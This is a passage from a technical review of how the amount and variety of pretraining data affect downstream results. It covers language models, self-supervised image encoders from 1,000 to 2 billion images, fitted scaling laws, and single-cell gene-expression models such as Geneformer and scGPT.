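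This study does not measure the pretraining gain, because it has no model trained from scratch on the specialised data. It does show that the gain depends on whether the pretraining data already contain some of the target data, a factor the Python formula leaves out. Mixing in target data early helped most when the rest of the pretraining data contained very little of it. In a controlled test with English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit of early mixing rose from about 2% to about 5% as the share of Japanese text in the rest of the pretraining data fell from 10% to 0.1%.

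### Lower loss and better results on tasks

The transfer law predicts a network's language-model loss on Python, which measures how well it predicts the next token, not whether it can write a working program, find a bug or answer a question about code. Using the law for labelled tasks would also require a reliable link between loss and task scores.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found such a link for the average error over many tasks, but left predictions for single tasks to later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined each of that study's 46 tasks separately. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to predict, or stayed flat before jumping. An average can hide these differences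 because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out.

The link also changed with the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages.

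Some of the irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. A test of common-sense questions gave a rising and falling curve in one set of models and a clean trend in another, but the two experiments differed in architecture and number of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in one set because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure comes from the models and tasks of a single earlier project, so it is not a universal rate. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods could make task scores more predictable.

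According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), pretraining loss tracks ability across changes in scale, architecture and training settings, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. A comparison of pretraining with training from scratch breaks that condition because it deliberately varies the data. A network pretrained on billions of characters of English and one trained only on Python may have the same loss on Python but differ in what they can do, for example in following instructions written in English. Effective data transferred could therefore understate or overstate the value of pretraining for a particular task.

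In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained more than 120 models and fitted power laws linking the loss on the pretraining data to the loss of a frozen probe on other datasets. On clinical tasks absent from pretraining, the exponent was up to 7.6 times larger for self-supervised models than for supervised ones. So a lower pretraining loss can carry over to labelled tasks, but how much depends on the kind of pretraining.

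For language models, direct evidence from task scores is less controlled. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes Swallow, a group of models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights that continued training in Japanese. Their average score on Japanese tests rose most over the first 20 billion tokens and was still rising at about 100 billion. They scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher than models that developers in Japan had trained from scratch. The two groups also differed in size and training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

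## Unlabelled image collections from a thousand images to billions

Most of the experiments so far kept the unlabelled data fixed and varied the labels. Researchers have also varied the number of unlabelled images, from 1,000 to 2 billion. Several of the resulting curves flatten, but at very different collection sizes: at 64,000 images for one small encoder, after about 100,000 for another, and at 2 billion for some tests of a very large one. Where a curve flattens depends on the size of the encoder, how long it trains, which images the collection contains and what the test measures.

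### One thousand to 100,000 images

In June 2026, four students at Delft University of Technology finished bachelor's theses on the small end of this range. All four used ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 5 to 6 million weights, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. They drew eight subsets of 1,000 to 100,000 images, each containing all the smaller ones, and ignored the labels during pretraining. They scored each frozen encoder with a linear probe.

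*How Does the Downstream Accuracy of Barlow Twins Scale with Pre-training Set Size?* (Olerinskiy, 2026) uses Barlow Twins, which trains a network to give matching representations to two altered copies of an image. The method also keeps the numbers within a representation uncorrelated, which prevents the network from giving every image the same output. The paper measures accuracy on VTAB-1k, a collection of 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled training images each. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three pretraining runs.

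| Pretraining images | All 19 tasks | Natural photographs (7 tasks) | Medical and satellite images (4 tasks) | Counting and geometry (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained encoder) | 24.4 | 9.5 | 57.0 | 21.3 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 67.9 | 27.2 |
| 4,000 | 35.1 | 24.0 | 69.1 | 27.7 |
| 16,000 | 36.6 | 27.6 | 70.0 | 27.7 |
| 100,000 | 39.2 | 31.9 | 71.2 | 29.6 |

The first 1,000 images raised the average by 9.3 points, and the other 99,000 added only 5.5. On natural photographs, each doubling of the pretraining set added about 1.6 points, with no sign of levelling off. On counting and geometry, scores plateaued between 1,000 and 16,000 images. Olerinskiy suggests that the encoder mostly learned features of photographs because it saw only photographs, but the experiment can't rule out that a network this small had reached its limit on the other tasks.

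Some tests can't show any improvement. In *Reducing Data for Vision Foundation Models*, Margulis (2026) tested the self-distillation method DINO on the same 19 tasks. On one of them, grading eye disease from retinal photographs, accuracy was 73.59% at every pretraining set size and for the untrained encoder, because the classifier always predicted the most common grade. Including this task makes the medical and satellite average look flatter.

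The other two theses report tests on CIFAR-10. Terziev (2026), *Reducing data in visual AI*, used masked autoencoders. Plotnikov (2026), *Reducing Data in Visual AI*, used I-JEPA, in which the network predicts the representation of hidden image regions instead of their pixels.

| Method | Length of pretraining | Test | Untrained encoder | 1,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 1,000 epochs | 19 tasks | 24.4 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
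| DINO | 200 epochs | 19 tasks | 24.4 | 24.1 | 42.5 |
| DINO | 200 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 79.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | up to 100,000 steps | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 59.6 | 69.5 |
| I-JEPA | 300 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 37.5 | 32.9 | 62.5 |

The two untrained scores on CIFAR-10 differ by 3.6 points, probably because the students set up their probes differently. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but large ones are informative. With 1,000 images, DINO did no better than an untrained encoder and I-JEPA did worse, while the masked autoencoder was far ahead of both. With 100,000 images, DINO led the masked autoencoder by almost 10 points. On the 19 tasks, DINO was also behind Barlow Twins with the fewest images and ahead with the most.

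Earlier work on larger collections found something similar. Margulis reports that El-Nouby and colleagues (2021) compared methods on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet and found that distillation methods such as DINO lost more accuracy on the smaller sets than masked prediction did. Olerinskiy notes that this ranking came from fine-tuned networks and reversed under linear probes. The theses used linear probes and still found masked prediction ahead on the smallest set, but they trained the methods for different lengths of time.

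Standard settings can also put a method at a disadvantage on small datasets. Masked autoencoders usually hide 75% of each image, a proportion their designers chose for large-scale pretraining. Terziev found that hiding 62.5% worked better with 4,000 images, by about 1.3 points on held-out Tiny-ImageNet images. The two settings tied at 16,000 images, and 75% was best at 64,000. A small collection may give the network too little to learn from when most of each image is hidden.

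### More images usually mean more training

If every encoder trains for the same number of epochs, those with larger pretraining sets also train for more steps. In Olerinskiy's experiment, 1,000 epochs took 4,000 steps with 1,000 images and 400,000 steps with 100,000. In Margulis's, 200 epochs took roughly 800 steps with 1,000 images, the smallest set. DINO may therefore have failed to beat an untrained encoder at that size because it trained for too few steps, not because 1,000 images contain too little information. Margulis did not try a longer run with 1,000 images.

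A longer run with 32,000 images helps to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of training steps. Training on 32,000 images for 600 epochs takes about as many steps as training on 100,000 images for 200 epochs.

| Pretraining images | Epochs | Images processed | CIFAR-10 accuracy, standard DINO | CIFAR-10 accuracy, DINO without small crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 200 | 6.4 million | 62.5 | 70.1 |
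| 32,000 | 600 | 19.2 million | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 20 million | 79.1 | 78.0 |

Standard DINO trains on two large and six small crops of each image. Tripling the dataset from 32,000 images while keeping the number of epochs fixed raised its accuracy by 16.7 points. Training three times as long on the original images raised accuracy by about 10.7 points, so only about 6 points required new images. Without the small crops, tripling the dataset raised accuracy by 7.9 points, and longer training accounted for about half of that gain. These shares are rough because some of the scores come from a single run.

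Giving every subset the same number of training steps does not solve this problem for other methods. Plotnikov trained I-JEPA on 32,000 images for 944 epochs, to match the steps of the 100,000-image run, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.6%. The network got steadily worse as it saw the same images repeatedly. Barlow Twins also declined when trained on 1,000 images. Its accuracy on held-out Tiny-ImageNet pictures peaked near epoch 580, then fell by about 15% in relative terms by epoch 1,000.

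A fairer design trains each encoder until its score on held-out images stops improving and keeps the best saved copy. Terziev did this with masked autoencoders but had to cap training at 100,000 steps. Runs with up to 16,000 images stopped improving before the cap, but all larger runs were still improving when they reached it. The accuracy curve flattens after 32,000 images, so it is unclear how much of the flattening comes from the data and how much from the cap.

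The results also depend on which copy of the model is kept. Olerinskiy kept the one that classified held-out Tiny-ImageNet images best. With 64,000 images, this score peaked around epoch 590, but accuracy on the 19 transfer tasks had peaked around epoch 250. Choosing copies by their transfer score would have added about 1.5 points at 64,000 and 100,000 images and almost nothing at the smallest sizes, so the published curve understates how much the larger collections helped. However, choosing this way requires labels from the final task.

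The clearest plateau in the four theses disappeared with a larger encoder. I-JEPA with ViT-Tiny scored 62.6% with 64,000 images and 62.5% with 100,000. With ViT-Small, whose representations are twice as long, the scores were 67.0% and 69.3%. The two encoders had scored almost the same with 16,000 images, so the larger one helped only with more data.

Training length contributed to the plateau too. Plotnikov also tried I-JEPA with a shallower predictor, the part of the network that guesses the hidden representations and is discarded after pretraining. With 100,000 images, this version reached 65.0% after 100 epochs but fell to 61.2% by epoch 300. The earlier score is higher than the 64.1% it reached at the end of training on 64,000 images, although checking earlier copies from that run might have raised its score as well. A stopping rule based on held-out Tiny-ImageNet pictures recovered only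 part of the drop.

### Tens of thousands to a million images

Contrastive learning seems to stop benefiting from additional images fairly early. Newell and Deng saw little improvement beyond 50,000 rendered images. For photographs, both Olerinskiy and Margulis cite Cole and colleagues (2022), who found little benefit beyond about 500,000.

For masked prediction, Bridge and colleagues also pretrained their small pet-outlining transformer on fewer than 200,000 ImageNet images. The gains over training from scratch, in mIoU points, are:

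| Labelled images | Gain with 45,000 unlabelled | Gain with 100,000 | Gain with 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9.00 | 12.18 | 13.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.40 | 8.31 | 9.09 |
| 6,000 | 0.91 | 2.93 | 3.69 |

Going from 45,000 to 100,000 images added 2 to 3 points, and doubling to 200,000 added only about 1. That last gain was still larger than the variation between runs, so more images still helped, but by less. All three encoders pretrained for 100 epochs, which gave the largest set the most training steps, so a shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the smaller gain. Bridge and colleagues think the network was too small to use more data. They did not test a larger one, but the I-JEPA results with ViT-Small make this explanation plausible.

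The crossover point also depends on the number of unlabelled images. With 6,000 labels, an encoder pretrained on 45,000 images is less than a point ahead of training from scratch, which might suggest that pretraining is about to stop helping. Pretraining on 200,000 images gives four times the gain at the same number of labels. The extra unlabelled images added 4.4 points with 250 labels and 2.8 with 6,000, so their contribution fell much more slowly than the total gain did.

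Performance on chest X-rays did not plateau as the pretraining set grew to 250,000 images. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, pretrained ViT-Small for 300 epochs on X-rays from one American collection, then fine-tuned it on 75,312 labelled X-rays from another to recognise 14 conditions. The pretraining method GMML hides groups of neighbouring patches and reconstructs them, and SiT also uses this kind of reconstruction. Performance was measured by AUROC, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

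| Method | 50,000 images | 100,000 images | 250,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| SiT | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.782 |
| GMML | 0.777 | 0.792 | 0.801 |

With five times as many images, DINO gained 0.054 and GMML gained 0.024, but GMML was ahead throughout. DINO again needed the most data, this time after full fine-tuning and with medical images.

The same network scored 0.648 when trained from random weights, so even 50,000 unlabelled X-rays produced a large gain. Part of that gain may come from the short training schedule, because Krones fine-tuned every network for only 30 epochs. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights reached 0.751 in the same 30 epochs. The weak baseline does not affect the comparison between pretraining set sizes.

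In this case, new images helped slightly more than extra passes over old ones. GMML scored 0.797 after 1,000 epochs on 100,000 X-rays and 0.801 after 300 epochs on 250,000, although the first run processed a third more images in total, counting repeats. The difference is small, about twice the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs.

### Two billion web images

Before 2025, most self-supervised image encoders had learned from ImageNet or from collections of around a hundred million pictures. The main alternative, CLIP, learns to match images with their captions and had been trained on billions of pairs from the web. CLIP encoders did better when researchers connected them to language models to answer questions about pictures. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*) tested whether this advantage came from the captions or from the different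 training images. They trained encoders of both kinds, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on the same 2 billion web images, and gave the self-supervised ones no captions.

They trained their self-supervised encoders, called Web-DINO, with the recipe of DINOv2, a successor to DINO. To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to a language model with 8 billion weights, and trained the language model and a small connecting network to answer questions about images. The 16 tests fall into four groups: general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions.

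With a single pass over the 2 billion images, Web-DINO's average score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, up to 7 billion. CLIP's scores mostly levelled off after 3 billion weights, and Web-DINO could beat CLIP on average from 5 billion upward. Masked autoencoders also kept improving from 1 to 5 billion weights. They did better than Web-DINO on text and charts but worse on the other groups.

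Fan and colleagues trained encoders of 1, 2 and 3 billion weights on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 300 epochs, and the larger ones were no better than the smaller ones. All three did worse than their counterparts trained on web images, on both question answering and ImageNet classification. Making a model larger can therefore stop improving results because there is too little data. Adding data can also stop helping if the model is too small.

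They also trained the 7-billion-weight encoder on between 1 billion and 8 billion images. The collection has only 2 billion different ones, so the larger figures count repeated passes, and above 2 billion the experiment measures training length. The four groups of tests gave different answers:

- Knowledge and vision-centric questions stopped improving at 2 billion images.
- General questions stopped improving at 4 billion.
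- Text and chart questions were still improving at 8 billion.

Whether the same encoder had reached a plateau therefore depended on the test. On older tests such as ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation, scores improved only modestly between 1 and 7 billion weights. These experiments include no untrained encoder, so they don't measure the gain from pretraining.

### Which images the collection contains

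Web pictures often contain signs, labels and diagrams, and Fan and colleagues suspected that large encoders were learning to read from them. They used another model to select two subsets of the collection, one of images containing any text (about half the collection) and one of images showing charts, tables or documents (1.3%). They trained Web-DINO encoders with 2 billion weights on each subset. Every encoder processed 2 billion images in total, so images in smaller subsets were repeated more often.

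| Encoder | Training images | Average score | General | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | Whole collection | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | Images with any text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | Charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 70.7 | 40.4 |
| CLIP | Whole collection, with captions | 53.0 | 72.2 | 36.1 |

Discarding almost 99% of the images raised the average score by 2.9 points. A model trained on the remaining 26 million images, each seen about 77 times, also read charts better than CLIP trained on all 2 billion with captions. The improvement depends on the filter matching the test, since one of the four groups of questions is about text and charts. Scores on general questions fell by 2.1 points. Keeping all images with text was safer, because it improved scores on text and charts and lowered the score in any other group by at most 0.8 points.

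DINOv2 shows the effect of selecting pretraining images differently. Its developers pretrained an encoder of about 1 billion weights on 142 million images chosen to resemble ImageNet and similar datasets. Fan and colleagues compared this encoder with their largest one and with a masked autoencoder pretrained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet and ADE20k scores come from linear probes, and higher is better in every column.

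| Encoder | Weights | Different images | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | Text and charts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-H | 0.6 billion | 1.28 million | 76.6 | 33.3 | 20.6 | 45.2 |
| DINOv2 | about 1 billion | 142 million | 86.0 | 49.0 | 21.2 | 47.9 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 2 billion | 86.4 | 42.6 | 55.1 | 59.9 |

Going from 142 million images to 2 billion made almost no difference to ImageNet results, even with seven times as many weights. The model trained on the larger collection scored 6.4 points lower on ADE20k segmentation, although the gap almost vanished when the test combined predictions from several image sizes. It scored 34 points higher on text and charts. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of data, network size and training length, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv2's images were closer to the older tests. The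 masked autoencoder also used smaller input images, which lowers its score on text.

Selection can also be combined with scale. DINOv3 trained an encoder of 7 billion weights on curated images, and a detector built on the frozen encoder narrowly outperformed competing detectors on COCO.

Matching the pretraining images to the final task matters for small collections too. Krones pretrained separate ViT-Small networks with GMML for 1,000 epochs, each on 100,000 images of one kind, and then fine-tuned them on chest X-rays. Pretraining on X-rays from a different source gave an AUROC of 0.797, retinal scans 0.774 and chest CT slices 0.757. Pretraining on 50,000 X-rays for less than a third as many epochs gave 0.777, about the same as the larger run on retinal scans. CT slices show the same organs as X-rays but look quite different, which may be why they helped least.

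Removing images at random can help too. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (October 2026) compared random subsets of seven datasets with the full sets at the same training budget. It reports that using fewer images improved results on some datasets, made little difference on others and worsened results on the rest. With a fixed number of steps, each added image means that the network sees the others less often, so a larger collection does not always give better results.

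### What the fitted laws cover

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a formula for the error on a final classification task that includes both data sizes:

E = E∞ + D_p^(−α)/λ_p + M^(−β)/λ_m + D_f^(−γ)/λ_f

D_p is the amount of pretraining data, M the size of the model and D_f the amount of fine-tuning data. E∞ is the floor, and the λs set the size of each term. The paper covers transformers with 2.5 to 38 million weights, pretrained on between 64,000 and 1.3 million ImageNet images.

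The pretraining appears to be supervised. Yang and colleagues used DeiT, a recipe for training vision transformers on labelled images, sampled the pretraining images class by class, and describe no self-supervised task. The exponents are therefore not evidence about how quickly self-supervised encoders improve with unlabelled data. These are the fitted values for the error rate:

| Final task | α (pretraining data) | β (model size) | γ (fine-tuning data) |
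|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 0.620 | 4.882 | 0.377 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.412 | 5.086 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.609 | 1.797 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.129 | 4.975 | 0.331 |

For the first three tasks, α is between 0.41 and 0.62, so ten times as much pretraining data reduces the pretraining term by 61% to 76%. If D_p counts images, the term calculated from the ImageNet100 constants is about 24 points of error with 64,000 images and 4 points with 1.28 million.

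The CIFAR-10 exponent of 10.1 can't be right. Raising 64,000 to the power −10.1 gives a number so close to zero that the formula predicts no effect of pretraining data anywhere in the range tested, whereas the measured errors fall as that data grows. Yang and colleagues interpret the exponent as an unusually strong dependence on pretraining data, but the fit probably failed to separate the terms. The model-size term has a similar problem, because the formula only allows error to fall as model size grows, and in some of their experiments it rose.

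The formula has two further limits. First, its terms are added together, so extra pretraining data reduces error by the same number of points whether there are 1,000 labels or 100,000. In the pet experiment, however, the value of extra unlabelled images fell by about a third as labels increased from 250 to 6,000. Second, the pretraining term grows without limit as D_p approaches zero, so the formula can't describe a network with no pretraining, and the experiments did not include one. It therefore can't be used to predict the gain from pretraining or the crossover point where pretraining stops helping.

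Two laws from 2026 are better supported in one respect, because their developers tested how well they predict results outside the fitted data or from runs that used less computation. *TESSERA v2* (2026) fitted power laws to encoders for satellite data with up to 278 million weights, and the law for encoder size also held for encoders of 0.5, 1 and 2 billion weights that were not used in the fit. A larger computing budget is best used for both a larger encoder and more data, while the projector, an extra module used only in pretraining, should stay about the same size.

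*TESSERA v2* also found that pretraining loss poorly predicted performance on the final tasks. Reaching a given task score took two to five times as much computation when networks were chosen by their loss as when they were chosen by the score itself. A law for an image encoder's pretraining loss, like the one Droppo and Elibol fitted for speech, could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much data a task needs.

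*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* adapts formulas from language modelling and adds a term for how often training repeats each image, to predict from short, low-compute runs when a smaller subset will do better. Because it keeps the encoder size fixed, it can't show whether a larger encoder would have made use of the extra images, as ViT-Small did between 64,000 and 100,000 images.

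## Gene expression in single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in one cell. Each cell gets a count for each of about 20,000 genes, and only a few thousand of those counts are above zero. Public atlases now exceed 100 million cells, and one of them, scBaseCount, holds about half a billion. Labels are much scarcer, because an expert has to decide what type each cell is, and measuring how cells respond to losing a gene takes a new experiment.

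Several groups have pretrained transformers on these atlases, hoping to repeat the success of language models. Geneformer, for example, ranks a cell's genes by how active they are compared with their usual level, hides 15% of them, and learns to predict the hidden genes. Its first version trained on about 30 million cells in 2021, and scGPT, another widely used model, trained on about 33 million.

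### A plateau well below the size of current atlases

DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*, tested whether pretraining on more cells produces better models. They pretrained 400 models of five kinds on fractions of a collection of 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 experiments. Some experiments used the pretrained encoder unchanged, which biologists call zero-shot use, and others fine-tuned it. Performance tended to plateau at a fraction of the cells that current models train on. They found no clear scaling law for data and advise developers to balance model size, data and computation instead of increasing all three.

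They define the saturation point as the smallest pretraining set that gives 95% of the best score. This makes tasks with different scores comparable, but it is a lenient rule when the score starts high. In Olerinskiy's experiment with Barlow Twins, the best accuracy on medical and satellite images was 71.2%, so the threshold is 67.6%. The encoder pretrained on 1,000 images scored 67.9%, so the task saturates there, even though the other 99,000 images added 3.3 points. If an untrained encoder reached 95% of the best score, the saturation point would be zero. After an early saturation point, extra cells therefore add little relative to the whole score, but they may still add a good part of the gain from pretraining.

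Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026) also found a plateau in a separate experiment with Geneformer, reported in *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*. They pretrained the model on 10,000 to 30 million cells and measured how often it identified the hidden genes in 50,000 other cells. Accuracy levelled off beyond about 1 million cells. Identifying hidden genes is the pretraining task itself, so a poor match between pretraining and a final task can't explain the plateau. With all 30 million cells, enlarging the network helped mainly when it was small, so network size doesn't seem to explain the plateau either.

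Their smaller set was a uniform sample of the larger one, which they acknowledge may have kept it unusually diverse. A million cells from a few laboratories might have produced a worse model.

### More donors help more than more cells

The distinction between the number of cells and their variety has been clearest in supervised training. In *scTab*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise 164 cell types from labelled cells, without pretraining. Their collection also had 22.2 million cells, from 5,052 donors. They reduced the training data by removing either random cells or whole donors, and tested the classifier on donors it had not trained on.

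Adding donors improved performance much more than adding cells did. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned cells and weights every cell type equally (1 is perfect). Expanding the training set from a subset of donors with 2.1 million cells to all donors, with 15.2 million cells, raised macro-F1 by 0.12 in the median organ system and by 0.045 in the one that gained least.

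This may be because a random tenth of the cells covers more people than a tenth of the donors. Each donor contributes about 4,400 cells on average, so a tenth of the cells still includes roughly 440 from each person, while a tenth of the donors is only about 500 people. Cells of one type from one person are alike, and a classifier for new patients has to learn how such cells differ between people.

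The same reasoning could explain the plateaus in self-supervised pretraining, at least where the smaller sets are random samples of the larger ones. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct support. It compares two Geneformer models of the same size, pretrained on equal amounts of data, one from the 2021 collection and one from a newer, more varied collection of 104 million cells. The newer data gave a lower pretraining loss, but newer experiments also detect more genes per cell, so variety may not be the only cause.

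*Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog, 2026) describes a similar result from Dibaeinia and colleagues, who studied how cells respond when researchers alter a gene. Given the same number of cells, a model predicted the response better if its training data showed that alteration in many biological contexts. The number of cells was only weakly related to success at this prediction.

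More varied data doesn't always help. In a talk on blood-forming cells, *When more isn't better*, Crawford (2026) reported that adding cancerous or experimentally altered cells to a collection of healthy ones did not consistently improve models of new cell states. The models also generalised poorly to cell types missing from their training data. The scTab result supports adding more donors of the same tissue, but not adding more kinds of unusual cell.

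### Scaling laws for the pretraining loss

Others have found power laws, but for the pretraining loss, and mostly in the number of weights. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, trained transformers with 533 to 100 million weights on 200,000 cells, using 512 genes from each. The loss fitted a power law with a floor:

L = 2.153·P^(−0.266) + 1.444

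P is the number of weights. Increasing P tenfold divides the gap between the loss and its floor by about 1.8. The largest network did slightly worse (1.477) than the next largest, which had 19 million weights (1.462), so the curve was already flat at the largest sizes.

Kendiukhov also varied the number of cells from 25,000 to 200,000, and the loss barely changed. Every run lasted 60,000 steps, or about 85 passes over the smallest training set but only 11 over the largest. The larger sets might have lowered the loss with more training, so the experiment doesn't give a usable scaling exponent for data.

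Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues found that Geneformer's loss on held-out cells also followed a power law in the number of weights, from 38 million to 316 million. All the models in that comparison trained on a tenth of the 104 million cells, so again the law doesn't describe how loss depends on the number of cells.

Sharipov and colleagues varied both. Their model compresses each cell into eight codes and predicts the codes of further cells of the same type. From 22 runs they fitted

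L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

where N is the number of weights and D the number of cells processed in training. The formula predicted the loss of four other runs to within 0.5%. That is less precise than it sounds, because most of the loss is the floor of 2.90. For the largest of these runs, with a billion cells processed, the formula predicted 2.960 and the measured loss was 2.948. The error is only 0.012, but it is a quarter of the measured loss above the floor. The run did better than predicted, so the formula at least doesn't exaggerate the benefit of data there. D also counts repeats, and a billion is about six passes over the 160 million training cells.

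Sharipov and colleagues argue that earlier studies found plateaus because they added data without enlarging the model, which lacked the capacity to use more cells. Their formula doesn't quite support this. The table gives the loss the formula predicts at the smallest and largest data sizes in the fit.

| Weights | 38 million cells | 362 million cells | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 3.33 | 3.18 | 0.15 |
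| 10.5 million | 3.15 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| 83.9 million | 3.11 | 2.96 | 0.15 |

The reduction is the same in every row because the formula adds its terms, like the one that Yang, Wei and colleagues fitted to images. To show that small models can't use more data, the formula would need an interaction term between model size and amount of data. The comparison of ViT-Small with ViT-Tiny did show such an effect in images, but the Geneformer experiments with larger networks on 30 million cells suggest the opposite.

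The law shows that loss on this kind of data can keep falling as datasets grow to hundreds of millions of cells. Sharipov and colleagues limit their claim to the pretraining loss and say that scores on biological tasks could still stay flat.

### How the loss can fall while task scores stay flat

One reason a lower loss may not make a network more useful is that the loss is an average over genes, and a few genes can dominate it. When Kendiukhov examined one of the largest networks gene by gene, the error had a correlation of 0.89 with how active the gene was. The error of a gene at the 90th percentile was ten times that of a gene at the 10th. A network can therefore lower its loss by predicting very active genes more accurately while learning nothing new about a weakly active gene that marks a rare cell type.

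Geneformer avoids some of this by ranking a cell's genes by how active they are relative to their usual level. But Chen, Schmidt and Henao found that the model tended to fill several gaps in the same cell with the same common gene, although a gene can appear only once in the list. Models pretrained on 30 million cells did this more than models pretrained on 1 million, so more data seems to have strengthened the tendency to predict common genes.

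The pretraining cells can also differ from the cells in the final task. During every run, Sharipov and colleagues tracked the loss on unaltered cells from a benchmark for predicting the effects of gene alterations. This loss fell sharply over the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of training and ended above its starting value. The loss on held-out cells from the atlas kept falling throughout. They suggest that the network increasingly fitted the atlas, which mixes many tissues and studies, at the expense of the narrow set of cells in the benchmark. A developer who tracked only the atlas loss would have kept training long after the network had become worse at modelling the benchmark cells.

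Even when a score closely tracks the loss, it may have little room to improve. Sharipov and colleagues used one small model to generate artificial cells of 131 types and compared their average gene activity with that of real cells. Over ten saved copies of the model, the loss fell from 3.61 to 3.09 and the correlation with real cells rose from 0.947 to 0.960, following the loss almost perfectly. A second sample of real cells, passed through the same compression, scored 0.964, so even a far better model could have added only 0.004.

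X-Cell is a family of models with 83 million to 3.1 billion weights. According to Sharipov and colleagues, its training loss follows a power law in model size, but its predictions of which genes change stop improving at about 1.6 billion weights. X-Cell's developers attribute the plateau to a lack of variety in the data.

### scGPT with its pretrained weights removed

In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) compared scGPT with the same network started from random weights to test whether pretraining was useful.

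Wong and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model scGPT on three datasets and trained a copy from random weights, with ten runs of each per dataset. The task was to predict how cells respond when the gene-editing tool CRISPR turns genes down or up. The test data included only altered genes or combinations that were absent from the training data. The main score was the correlation between the predicted and measured changes in gene expression relative to untreated cells.

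The average scores differed by 0.004 (P = 0.89), and by 0.01 on the 20 genes that changed most (P = 0.75). Loading only some of the pretrained weights made no significant difference either. Loading everything except the transformer blocks, the part meant to capture relations between genes, gave slightly higher average scores than loading all the weights.

The tests pooled runs from all three datasets, and differences between datasets add noise that could hide a small gain. But a gain of 0.004 would hardly matter even if it were real. Both networks used the learning rate and the 15 epochs recommended for fine-tuning the pretrained model, which if anything put the randomly initialized network at a disadvantage.

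Pretraining had little room to help on this task because altered cells resemble one another closely. Their average is already a good guess, and a model has to detect small differences to improve on it. Wong and colleagues also tested a baseline with no network, which predicted the average of all altered cells in the training data whichever gene was tested, and it beat scGPT by 0.10. Removing the transformer from scGPT and training the rest from random weights changed the score by only 0.02, and the reduced model trained about 20 times faster.

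The result is strong evidence that scGPT's pretraining didn't help with this task. Wong and colleagues used one training set size per dataset, so we can't tell from their result at what size, if any, pretraining starts or stops helping. The result still differs from those for speech and images, where pretraining helped most when labelled sets were small.

### From one labelled cell per type to 15 million

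Pretraining looks better for recognising cell types from very few examples. Hou, Yang and colleagues compared 13 pretrained models on more than fifty datasets in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (2026). In one experiment, they repeatedly picked five cell types at random from a recently published dataset and gave a classifier one or five labelled cells of each. The classifier compared cells using either a model's representation or the raw gene activity, and assigned each remaining cell to the type whose examples were most similar.

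With one labelled cell per type, raw gene activity gave an average accuracy of 0.54, and with five it gave 0.88. Five of the 13 models, including scGPT, consistently did better than raw activity, while four did much worse. On a liver dataset, most of the models did much better than raw activity with one labelled cell per type, but with five, raw activity matched the best of them. The advantage on that dataset therefore disappeared between 5 and 25 labels in total. The comparison is with raw data, not with the same network at random weights, so this isn't a crossover in the strict sense.

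The advantage lasted longer on a harder problem, in which the classifier had to distinguish tumour, normal tissue and two kinds of immune region in samples from kidney and lung cancers. With five labelled examples of each, most of the pretrained models beat raw gene activity.

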